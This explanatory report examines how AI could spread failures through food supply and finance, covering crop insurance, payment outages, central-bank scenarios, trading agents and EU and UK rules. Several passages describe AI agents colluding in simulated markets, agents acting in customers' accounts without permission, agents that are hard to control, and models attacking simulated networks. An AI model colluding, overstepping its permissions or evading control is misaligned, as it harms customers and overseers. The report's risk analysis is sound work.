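Large price moves also drain cash from firms that have hedged correctly. Suppose a merchant agrees to buy a million bushels of wheat from farmers after harvest at $6 each and sells futures for the same amount at $6. If wheat rises to $10, the merchant has to pay $4 million to the exchange at once. His agreement with the farmers is now worth $4 million more, but he won't receive that money until he sells the grain. In 2008, such payments exhausted the credit lines of many American merchants, and some stopped offering farmers prices for future delivery.

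### How farm losses reach banks and insurers

The American farm crisis of the 1980s is a clear case of financial losses spreading from farms to their lenders. High interest rates and weak exports left many farmers unable to repay their loans, and the land securing those loans lost value. More than 200 farm banks failed during the decade. The Farm Credit System, a national network of lenders owned by farmers, lost about $4.6 billion in 1985 and 1986, and Congress authorised a rescue of up to $4 billion.

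Small rural banks are most exposed because their borrowers get into financial trouble at the same time. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, $60 million of them to farmers, and $10 million of its own capital. If a fifth of the farm loans go bad and the bank recovers half the money owed on them, it loses $6 million, or 60% of its capital. A national bank with the same ratio of capital to loans, but only 2% of its loans in farming, would lose 2% of its capital.

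Crop insurance can keep farm losses from reaching banks. After the American drought of 2012, crop insurers paid farmers about $17 billion. The government shares the insurers' losses, so taxpayers bore most of the shortfall and rural lenders remained financially healthy. In a country without such a scheme, farmers and their lenders would have borne much more of the loss.

A failed buyer can also leave farmers unable to repay their banks. Eastern Livestock, one of the largest cattle brokers in the United States, collapsed in 2010 after its bank froze its accounts. Its cheques to ranchers bounced, and it owed more than 700 sellers about $130 million. Human fraud caused the collapse, but an outage that stopped a solvent buyer from paying could have the same effect for a few days.

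Cyberattacks on food companies also affect insurers. Kulkarni and colleagues describe how malicious software disabled 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops at the snack company Mondelez in 2017, at a cost of about $180 million. The same software hit many Ukrainian banks. Mondelez's insurer, Zurich, refused to pay a claim of about $100 million on the grounds that the attack was an act of war, and the two companies settled in 2022. A food company that relies on insurance to cover such a loss may wait years for the money.

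### Models that decide on loans and payouts

Some lenders use machine-learning models to decide whether to lend to farmers who have no credit history. Apollo Agriculture, a Kenyan company, combines satellite data with information from farmers to decide who gets seed and fertiliser on credit. There is little public evidence on how such models perform in bad seasons, which matter most because many borrowers default at the same time.

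The failures of satellite-based insurance are better documented. The insurer pays when a measure such as rainfall or the greenness of vegetation falls below a set level, without sending someone to inspect each field. This is fast and cheap, but the measure may miss a real loss. In a 2016 study of livestock insurance in northern Kenya, Jensen, Barrett and Mude found that the insurance removed about 63% of herders' exposure to severe losses that struck a whole area. Insured herders still bore 69% of their total risk of severe losses, because many animals died for reasons that affected only one herd.

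Malawi's drought insurance failed much more seriously in 2016. The government had paid about $4.7 million for cover from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The agency's model, which used satellite rainfall data, estimated that the drought would affect about 21,000 people, too few for a payout, while the government was seeking help for more than six million. A review found that the model assumed farmers were planting a slow-growing type of maize, although many had switched to a faster one that needed rain at different times. The agency corrected the model and paid $8.1 million, but the money arrived months after the government had declared an emergency.

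The Malawian model used fixed formulas rather than AI, but a trained model could make the same mistake if farmers changed their crops after its training data ended. The government was the only policyholder, so one wrong assumption delayed the payout for the entire country.

India limits this danger by combining satellite-based estimates with field measurements. Since 2023, its national crop insurance scheme has given the satellite estimates a weight of at least 30% in assessing rice and wheat yields. Suppose the insurer pays when the yield falls below 80% of normal, the true yield is 60%, and the satellite estimate is too high at 72%. With accurate field measurements alone, the payout is (80 − 60)/80, or 25% of the insured sum. With a 30% weight on the satellite estimate, the combined yield is 63.6% and the payout is 20.5%. With the satellite estimate alone, the payout is only 10%.

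If the farmer's bank relies on the same satellite data as the insurer that refused her claim, it may also conclude that her crop is healthy and so have no reason to give her more time to repay. No published case shows this happening, but an insurer and a lender could easily buy from the same data company without knowing it.

### A two-day payment outage in one city

An illustrative example shows how far a payment failure might spread. Suppose every card, phone payment and cash machine in a city stops working for two days, far longer than a typical outage. The figure for cash comes from the Australian research, and the rest are assumptions:

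- The city has 800,000 adults, who normally buy A$12 million of food a day in shops for themselves and their children, or A$15 per adult.
- Three-quarters of adults carry A$65 each, and the rest carry nothing.
- With cash alone, shops can serve customers fast enough for only 40% of normal sales.
- Fresh food makes up A$4 million of daily sales. Of this, A$1 million spoils if it does not sell on its usual day, A$1 million can wait one extra day, and A$2 million can wait two.
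- Deliveries continue as normal, and shops sell the oldest food first.

The outcome depends mainly on whether shops' tills can store card payments until the network returns, as some did in Louisiana. If they can, sales continue. The example assumes that customers would normally pay for 85% of their food electronically and that 3% of the stored payments later fail.

| Over two days | Tills store card payments | Tills take only cash | Tills do not work |
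|---|---|---|---|
| Food sold | A$24 million | A$9.6 million | Nothing |
| Fresh food spoiled | None | A$1.4 million | A$3 million |
| Payments that later fail | A$0.6 million | None | None |

In the cash-only case, people carry A$39 million between them, which is more than the A$24 million that two days' food costs, but a quarter of adults carry none and the tills are too slow. If one adult in ten, or 80,000 people, has no food at home, between 20,000 and 80,000 people have neither food nor cash. The low figure assumes that people without food are as likely as anyone else to carry cash, and the high figure assumes that none of them do. Feeding those with neither for two days would cost between A$0.6 million and A$2.4 million, so allowing small purchases on credit, like Ohio's $50 limit, could prevent the harm in this case.

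Panic buying would make it worse. If everyone with cash tried to buy two days' food on the first morning, demand would reach A$18 million, nearly four times what the tills could sell that day. People with no food at home might not get served. Ordering software could add to the problem if it treated two days of low sales as a fall in demand and cut the next delivery just as shoppers returned.

The shops' missed sales of A$14.4 million in the cash-only case are about 4% of a month's trade, and many customers would buy the food later. Few grocers would fail to pay their suppliers because of a loss that size. A longer outage is much more dangerous, because food that can keep for two days starts to spoil. If the tills were down for five days, A$15 million of fresh food would spoil, five times as much as in two days. The shops would also miss A$60 million of sales, about 17% of a month's trade.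 Small grocers might then pay their dairies late and ask their banks for credit, and the banks would start to bear part of the loss.

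## Expert assessments and official stress scenarios

The example of a two-day payment outage depends on assumptions that anyone can check and change. Officials and scientists also rely largely on such assumptions to judge what AI agents might do to food or finance, because AI agents have not yet caused a large failure in either.

Experts can identify dangers that are not yet in the historical record, but they are much worse at estimating how likely an event is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that the forecasts were barely better than simple rules such as expecting no change.

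It helps to break each warning into steps and ask which of them anyone has observed. If a chain has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 33% chance of happening. At 50% a step, the chance is 3%. People easily miss this in a vivid scenario, because each added detail makes the story seem more believable even though it lowers the probability.

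Official warnings probably overstate the risk, because an official may lose her job for missing a crisis but loses little by warning of one that never comes. Companies that sell AI have an incentive to understate it. Officials also read one another's reports, so agreement among five central banks is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

### How AI could worsen familiar financial risks

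The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the whole of the European Union's financial system. In a report for its scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, begin with five long-standing sources of financial crises and ask how AI could amplify them. The table gives one plausible route for each:

| Source of risk | Example without AI | How AI could make it worse |
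|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A bank makes ten-year loans with money that depositors can withdraw today | Customers find a flaw in an AI system they don't understand, and all withdraw |
| Common exposures | Many banks own the same bonds | Lenders use similar models and misjudge the same loans |
| Interconnectedness | One bank's losses fall on the banks that lent to it | Many firms depend on the same few AI providers |
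| Lack of substitutes | A single clearing house handles a type of contract | An AI provider fails and its customers can't switch in time |
| Leverage | A fund borrows £9 for every £1 of its own | Years of good results lead managers to trust a model and borrow more |

These routes can combine. Suppose a fund's model was trained only on data from calm years and estimates the worst likely fall in the fund's assets at 5%. Relying on that estimate, the managers borrow £9 for every £1 of the fund's own capital, so a 5% fall would cost half that capital. Prices then fall by 12%. The fund's assets lose £1.20 for every £1 of its capital, so its lenders bear the remaining 20p, and the fund has to sell everything. If other funds relied on similar models, they have to sell at the same time, and prices fall further.

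Most steps in this chain predate AI. Funds were already borrowing too much because they trusted bad models, and their forced sales have often made price falls worse. The new step is that many firms might trust similar AI models, and the evidence for it comes mainly from laboratory tests. The Bank of England's April 2025 framework for monitoring AI, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, similarly argues that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

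Cecchetti and colleagues also rank eleven features of AI by importance. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems comes first, followed by the small number of providers and the similarity of models. Speed is fifth and malicious use seventh. The British survey supports the top two rankings, since few firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI they bought and three suppliers dominated cloud services.

The ranking of malicious use was soon out of date. By July 2026 the Bank of England considered cyber risk the most immediate concern from advanced AI, because the newest models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Cecchetti and colleagues had themselves warned that the uses of AI receiving attention might not be the ones most likely to cause systemic trouble. A ranking that can change so much in seven months is a poor basis for fixed rules. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy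 governor for financial stability, told a conference in June 2026 that policymakers should expect more frequent surprises from technology, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* contains three scenarios for frontier AI, the most capable models available. The scenarios depend on how fast the models' hacking capabilities improve, how soon criminals and hostile states gain access to them, and how quickly firms fix their software.

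| | What happens | Known flaws still unfixed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead | Roughly stable | Constant patching causes outages, and firms come to depend on a few AI providers |
| Middle case | Large firms adapt, but many smaller suppliers don't | Grow mainly outside the largest firms | One supplier's failure, or its decision to shut down as a precaution, hits many firms at once |
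| Worst case | Attackers get much better tools and firms adapt too slowly | Rise sharply | Attackers exploit the same flaw at many firms, and payments and trading stop |

If AI finds more software flaws, even a bank that fixes them all should expect more outages, because fixes sometimes cause them. Suppose a bank learns of 100 flaws a month and fixes them all, and each fix has a 0.2% chance of causing an outage. The bank should expect an outage from patching about once every five months. If AI raises the number of known flaws to 500 a month and the bank still fixes them all, it should expect one about every month. If it can fix only 300 a month, it should expect one about every seven weeks, and after a year it will also have 2,400 unfixed flaws that attackers could use.

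There is good evidence that AI finds software flaws faster than people can deal with them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them, or 7%, to its maintainers. Some of the rest will be false alarms, but someone has to check each one. Well-staffed defenders can keep pace, at least for a while. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

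The evidence for successful attacks is weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the latest ones could carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated company networks with little human help. In a separate test of working out how a program functions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed about 12 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated networks. In a real bank, staff and monitoring software might notice the intruder after the first step and block it. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, stresses that the tests do not show models reliably breaking into well-defended targets.

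The objection is fair, but it may not hold for long. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since those tests. The Bank also cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by that estimate an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between August and December 2026. Users can often remove the safeguards from open-weight models easily.

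The Bank warned in July that hurried patching could itself cause outages, and in November the US director of national intelligence blamed patching for failures at the National Security Agency. The failures support the Bank's argument more strongly because the warning came first. But they support only the link between AI-discovered flaws and ordinary outages. No attack or faulty patch has stopped payments across a whole country, which could happen in the worst case.

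In November 2026 the Bank of England put more emphasis on cyber and operational risks. It reported that open-weight models had improved further and that recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents were to control, individually and in groups. It also warned that financial firms were becoming more interconnected through shared technologies and providers, many of which food companies also use.

### Which AI risk officials mean

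Official warnings about "AI risk" often combine different dangers. AI may make bad decisions for a firm or help criminals attack it. Investors may lose money if AI companies earn less than expected. A fall in AI companies' share prices could damage banks even if every AI system worked perfectly.

In a Federal Reserve survey from November 2026, 87% of the people consulted cited AI as a risk to financial stability. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices if AI companies' profits slowed. The 87% is therefore almost no evidence about trading agents. It also measures how many people named a risk, not how likely they thought it was, so it could have been just as high if all of them had put the chance of a crisis at 2%.

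The same care is needed with the letter that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, sent to G20 governments at the end of August 2026. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes his warning that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". He was mainly concerned that models were getting better at exploiting software flaws. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports that he also warned that concentrated and intertwined investments could lead to a fall in prices. Quoting the letter as evidence against autonomous trading would attribute to Bailey a claim he didn't make.

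### Trading agents

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, meaning traders' ability to buy and sell without moving the price much (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Each danger could plausibly arise through a chain of events. The evidence is strongest for collusion, because trading programs in simulations have learned to trade less aggressively without communicating. The remaining steps toward collusion in real markets are less certain. Firms would have to let their agents learn from live profits for long enough, there would have to be few human traders to undercut them, and regulators would have to miss the collusion.

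The danger to liquidity starts with AI agents that earn money by continuously offering to buy and sell. Suppose ten firms' agents do this in wheat futures and have all learned that they lose money when prices jump. After a surprise harvest report, all ten stop offering to trade. That protects each firm, but a miller who needs a hedge that afternoon finds nobody to sell him one. Human dealers have often done the same in a panic, so agents would worsen the problem only if they withdrew faster, or in greater numbers, than people do.

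The Bank of England suggested in 2025 that an AI trading agent could learn that it earns more in volatile markets and start trading in ways that cause volatility. Nobody has reported this in a real market. A firm's risk limits would probably stop its agent from taking positions large enough to disturb a large market, but a thinly traded farm contract would be easier to disturb.

All three chains depend on AI having authority to trade, which it lacks for now. The Bank reported in July 2026 that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. In October 2025 Hall told a committee of MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. His statement a year later is consistent with this, because it was about what agents could do if firms gave them more freedom.

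Real markets provide a little evidence about less autonomous AI. In October 2024, the IMF reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like company shares) replaced their holdings about once a month, while most actively managed ones took more than a year. The AI-driven funds also traded more during the turmoil of March 2020. That fits the fear that such funds sell together under stress, but there were few of them, and frequent trading can also result from a fund's strategy.

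Better evidence may come from Project Logos, which the Bank is running with the BIS's innovation centre in London. In the project, AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market so that central banks can watch how the agents behave as a group. It will have the same limits as other simulations, but supervisors could compare its results with their confidential data on what real firms hold.

### Could AI agents start a bank run?

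Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described a faster kind of bank run in a speech in Milan, Barr (2026), in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. His argument has five steps:

1. Customers allow AI agents to move their savings.
2. Many agents notice the same thing at once, such as a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign that the bank is in trouble.
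3. They transfer the money immediately, without waiting for their owners.
4. The bank loses cash faster than it can raise more.
5. Supervisors have only minutes to respond.

The fourth step depends more on how fast deposits leave than on how much leaves. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1.5 billion of cash, and can raise another £200 million an hour by pledging its bonds. Agents manage 30% of the deposits, and 80% of that money, or £2.4 billion, leaves. If it leaves evenly over eight hours, the bank pays out £300 million an hour, raises £200 million an hour, and still has £700 million of cash at the end of the day. If it leaves in ten minutes, the bank runs out of cash with almost £900 million of transfers still to make.

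The outcome also depends on the share of deposits that agents control. With the same figures, the bank would survive the ten-minute run if agents managed less than about 19% of its deposits. The share is probably tiny at present, although no regulator publishes it.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical obstacles and customers' inertia make such a run unlikely any time soon. A saver with £20,000 at 1% who could get 4% elsewhere gives up £600 a year, yet many people never move. An agent would overcome that inertia only once the customer had set it up, and customers who won't change banks for £600 a year may not bother. Business finance departments seem more likely to start using agents, because they have more money at stake, often more than the insured limit.

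Some evidence supports the early steps. According to a report of Barr's Milan speech, AI agents have already tried to act in customers' accounts without permission. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows that the fourth step can happen even when people make the decisions, but no known run has involved AI agents.

Barr wants banks to confirm that a customer has agreed to each specific action, and wants technical limits on what agents can do. These measures would help against fraud and mistakes, but less against a run, because every customer involved might have given clear permission. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee similarly said that deposits could move dangerously fast even when every agent works as intended. A short delay on large transfers would directly slow the withdrawals, though customers who noticed it might take it as a sign that the bank was failing.

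Barr also raised the possibility of herding in trading, arguing that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data might respond similarly to news, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Experiments on herding have had mixed results.

### Warnings about AI in food production

Scientists were writing about systemic risks from AI in farming before most farms used it. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) surveys the use of AI in farming, forestry and fishing and identifies four kinds of risk: biased algorithms that allocate resources unfairly, unequal access to the technology, cascading failures and disruptions from outside the system, and gains in efficiency that make a system less able to absorb shocks.

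*Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* (Tzachor, Devare and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic account of AI's risks in farming alone. It describes models that learn from unsuitable data, models that raise yields but harm soil and water, and accidents or attacks that affect many farms at once.

The last of these is clearest when one algorithm manages a whole monoculture. Suppose many wheat growers buy the same system because it gives the best yields, and it controls when they water, fertilise and spray. A bad update or an attacker could make it apply the wrong dose of weedkiller. Every farm that uses it would spray within the same few days, because the crop is at the same stage everywhere, and the plants would die before growers could share what they had seen.

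Plant breeding offers a precedent for a shared weakness. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop, because roughly 85% of it had a genetic trait that made it vulnerable. Seed companies had spread the trait to make hybrid seed cheaper to produce. They returned to older methods, and the next harvest was much better.

The size of the loss depends on the system's market share and the damage per farm. If one system managed 20% of a country's wheat and a fault cut the yield on those farms by 30%, the national harvest would fall by 6%. American wheat production fell by about 10% in 2021, largely because of drought, but shops did not run out of bread. A single bad season caused by software would therefore ruin many growers and strain their banks, but it would be unlikely to leave a rich country short of bread. Supplies of greenhouse vegetables, milk and chicken would be more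 vulnerable, because nobody can store a year's worth of them.

Events since 2022 have supported parts of these warnings. The solar storm of May 2024 was the kind of outside shock Galaz and colleagues had in mind. The failure of Malawi's drought insurance resembled the problem of unsuitable data Tzachor and colleagues describe. The attack on refrigeration in French shops exploited shared equipment.

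But none of these cases involved AI that made its own decisions, and the French attack struck shops, which farm researchers had largely left out. The most alarming step, in which farmers hand control of a whole crop to one system, has not happened on a national scale. The scientists were right about the weaknesses of shared technology, but nobody has yet tested their claims about AI itself.

### The case that AI lowers risk

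AI can also prevent failures, and some of the evidence for this comes from real use, unlike the evidence for most of the warnings. Attackers can no longer find the bugs that Mozilla fixed. Similarly, a model that detects a failing compressor a day early gives a shop time to move its frozen food.

Weather forecasting has improved too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its traditional one in February 2025, and reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures. Later that year the Indian government sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would begin. A farmer who sows too early can lose her seed to a dry spell, so a reliable forecast protects her income and the lender who financed the seed.

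The Indian scheme also shows how a benefit can create a shared risk. Farmers who don't have the forecast guess differently, so in any year some lose their seed and others don't. The forecast helps most of them do better in most years, but when it is wrong, millions may make the same mistake. It could still be well worth having if, for example, it cuts the chance of losing the seed from 20% to 8%, which would reduce average seed losses by 60%. The government could keep a reserve of seed or arrange insurance for years when many farmers lose their seed at once.

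The argument that AI makes decisions more varied is weaker. A bank with better data can tailor a loan to a particular farm, and firms can train their models on different records. But the experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests that capable models from rival companies behave more alike than weak ones do. Firms would probably have to seek variety deliberately, but a single firm gains little by using a slightly worse model to reduce systemic risk.

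The benefits also depend on how firms use AI. In payments, the Bank of England highlights a tension that IMF staff had described: an AI model may give different answers to the same request, but a payment system must produce one definite result. In a sensible design, the agent proposes a payment, and fixed rules check the amount, the recipient and the customer's permission. If an agent ordered forty loaves by mistake, the payment would fail the check and the household would lose nothing.

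Neither side can yet show AI's net effect on risk. Better forecasts and earlier repairs reduce small, frequent losses, and firms can measure that reduction within a year or two. Rare, large losses become more likely when firms share models and suppliers, but they may not occur for decades. A company that judges AI by its own results will therefore see mostly the benefits, even if the risk to the whole system is growing.

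### Finance has scenarios, food has lists

Research on finance is further along. Central banks can require firms to report their holdings and their use of AI, and can test many firms at once against the same hypothetical crisis. The Bank of England already runs cyber stress tests of this kind and is adding AI scenarios to them. Reuters reports that the Bank's work on AI agents will focus on herding, and that the Bank rejected MPs' charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

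The studies of food mostly list hazards and seldom estimate how many farms would have to fail, for how long, or what stocks would cover the gap. This is partly because the data do not exist. Testing the wheat example would require each system's market share, which USDA's survey cannot supply. The researchers also lacked a bank supervisor's power to make companies answer questions.

Even in finance, a scenario without probabilities can be hard to use. The Bank of England calls its three scenarios indicative. A bank can use them to check whether it could restore its systems from scratch, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing. To decide that, it would need to know whether the worst case has a 1% or a 20% chance over the next few years, and no supervisor has given a figure.

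Few works cover food and finance together. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a failure that spreads to finance from the rest of the economy, but their example is an AI system that runs an energy grid or a telecoms network. The most useful scenario on food is in a 2015 study by Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. In it, bad weather and crop disease cut world maize output by 10%, soybeans by 11%, and wheat and rice by 7% each. Grain prices rise several-fold, countries ban exports, and European share prices fall by 10%. The scenario does not involve AI, but it traces the damage from crops to financial markets, which the studies of AI have not done.

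In 2023 Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge estimated the five-year losses in world output from two more disasters. The estimates were $5 trillion for a food and water crisis caused by extreme weather and $3.5 trillion for a cyberattack on a major payment system. They modelled the two separately. If both struck together, the total could be well above $8.5 trillion, because importers could not pay for replacement grain and shops could not sell all the food they still had.

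## Financial rules and how they treat AI agents

Most financial rules apply to an activity, such as trading or lending, whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent carries it out. An agent can't hold a licence or pay a fine, so the duties and penalties fall on the firm that uses it. Regulators therefore already have power over any agent a bank uses, but they have much less power over a fault that many firms share, because each firm is responsible only for itself.

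### Controls on automated trading

The European Union's main law on automated trading is MiFID II, a directive that took effect in January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. This definition covers both simple programs and trained AI agents, such as one that trades wheat futures in Paris.

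Detailed EU standards from 2017 require a firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market and release it with caps on, for example, the size of its positions. Software must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before the order leaves the firm. If wheat trades at €200 a tonne and the price limit is 5%, the software blocks an order to sell at €150. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. At the rate Knight Capital lost money in 2012, it would have lost less than $1 million in that time. The firm also needs a kill switch to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately.

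Testing is the weakest of these controls for an AI agent. The firm must repeat the tests before any substantial update, and it knows when it is updating a rule-based program. But an AI agent can change without the firm touching it if a supplier alters the underlying model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents whose behaviour shifts as they interact with others. Tests can miss rare faults too. If an agent misbehaves in one trading session out of 1,000, a test of 200 sessions has an 82% chance of missing the fault.

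American rules depend on the market. The SEC rule that Knight broke covers brokers' access to the stock market. A broker must control its own limits, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Farm futures come under the CFTC, which proposed in 2015 to make trading firms test their algorithms and install kill switches. It dropped that plan in 2020 and adopted three broad principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions, run its own checks on every electronic order, and report serious disruptions to the CFTC. Brokers that guarantee customers' futures trades must also screen their orders against limits. An agent trading Chicago wheat is therefore subject to automatic limits at the broker and at the exchange, but the CFTC has no detailed rule on how the agent's owner must test it.

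None of these limits would catch many firms doing the same thing. Suppose 50 firms each have a limit of 1,000 wheat contracts. Their agents all read the same mistaken harvest report, and each sells 800. No firm breaks its limit, but together they sell 40,000 contracts in a market that can absorb 10,000 without a large fall in price. A regulator could prevent this by capping every firm at 200 contracts, but the cap would also stop a merchant from making an ordinary hedge on a quiet day. Price limits fail in a similar way because they fall with the market. If each order may be up to 2% below the last price, ten orders that are each 1% below the one before will all pass, and the price will fall by 9.6%.

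Circuit breakers are triggered by price, so they work no matter how many firms are selling. When the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These breakers tripped four times in March 2020. They don't protect farmers, because wheat prices can crash without moving an index of company shares, but wheat futures have their own daily price limits. The EU has no market-wide breaker, but MiFID II requires each exchange to be able to pause its own trading.

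| Control | What it checks | Effect when 50 firms each sell 800 wheat contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | One order or one firm's position | None, because every order passes |
| Firm's kill switch | One firm's trading | None, because no firm sees anything wrong |
| Exchange's pause or daily limit | The price of one contract | Stops or limits trading after a large fall |
| US market-wide breaker | The S&P 500 index | None, unless shares fall too |

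### Who oversees the suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, aims to keep financial firms' technology running. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company selling these firms cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a technology provider. An AI developer that sells a bank access to its model therefore qualifies. The bank has to record the contract in a register and manage the risk. The developer comes under direct supervision only if the three EU financial regulators use data from such registers to designate it as critical.

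They designated 19 companies on 18 November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists eight of them: Microsoft, IBM, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, the telecoms company Orange, the IT company Tata Consultancy Services, and two suppliers of financial data, Bloomberg and London Stock Exchange Group. The others include Oracle, SAP, Accenture and the data-centre company Equinix. Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out computers, but the 19 include no company that is mainly an AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

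On 2 December 2026, officials at an event in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). EU regulators are due to update their list of critical ICT third-party providers every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025).

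A designated company must provide annual risk analyses and accept on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports about 30 EU-level supervisors, fewer than two per company, although staff from national regulators join the inspection teams. Regulators can fine a company that withholds information up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with yearly sales of $100 billion could be fined up to about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million in total.

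The regulators can only recommend that a supplier fix a weakness. If it refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. Banks would struggle to leave a large cloud company at short notice, so the threat is not very credible. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, also report doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies.

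Britain has a separate regime for critical third parties. The Treasury chooses them, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA oversee them jointly. Oversight of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle began on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer. All nine must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, but only for the services that matter to the whole financial system.

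Some AI models come under these regimes indirectly. Many banks reach an AI developer's model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, and supervisors can ask how the cloud company manages its own suppliers. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests this route for companies further down the supply chain. It points out that a global outage occurred on the day the EU list came out. The outage was at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and is not on the list.

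Both regimes mainly address whether a service is available and secure, and do much less about a service that works but produces wrong output. For example, BlackRock supplies other financial firms with Aladdin, an investment management platform. British regulators could now take up an Aladdin outage with BlackRock directly, but there would be no outage to report if the platform ran perfectly and gave 200 funds the same poor estimate of risk. Similarly, designating the developer of an AI model that many lenders rely on would help much more with common outages than with correlated decisions.

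### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest law on AI in either jurisdiction. Its strictest general duties apply to systems whose purpose is on a list of "high-risk" uses, regardless of how much freedom the systems have. Two of the listed uses are financial.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a person can repay a loan | Yes |
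| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Judging whether a company can repay a loan | No |
| Pricing crop, livestock or property insurance | No |
| Detecting fraud | No |
| Trading shares or futures | No |
| Releasing payments or moving a bank's cash | No |

This division produces odd results. Suppose two neighbours ask the same bank for the same seed loan. The model that scores the one who farms in her own name is high-risk, but the model that scores the other's company is not. The act also imposes fewer requirements on an agent that moves £1 billion of a bank's cash overnight than on a model that decides on a £5,000 loan to an individual.

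The list makes sense for its purpose, which is to protect individuals from unfair or careless decisions about their lives. A person refused a loan needs that protection more than a bank's trading desk does. But a scoring model could be fair, well documented and properly supervised, and still cause every bank that uses it to lose money in the same bad harvest.

A firm that uses a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, check the data it feeds in, and keep logs. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Reed and colleagues regard suspension as the one absolute duty among these, since the rest require only suitable care. The act treats banks that already follow financial rules on internal governance as meeting the duty to monitor. Developers must design high-risk systems so that a person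 can halt them safely, for instance with a stop button. This requirement covers credit scoring, where decisions can usually wait, but not trading, which the act leaves to the older rules.

The high-risk duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and insurance. Even then, the duties will not apply to a model already on the market until its design changes significantly. Other parts of the act do apply, including new transparency duties, which Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers. A bank's chatbot, for example, has to make clear that it is not a person.

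Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term that has a different meaning in finance. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A cyberattack could stop a payment system, but the list does not include herding by trading agents.

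### Are existing rules enough?

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused British authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. By early December the Treasury had designated the cloud companies but no specialist AI developer.

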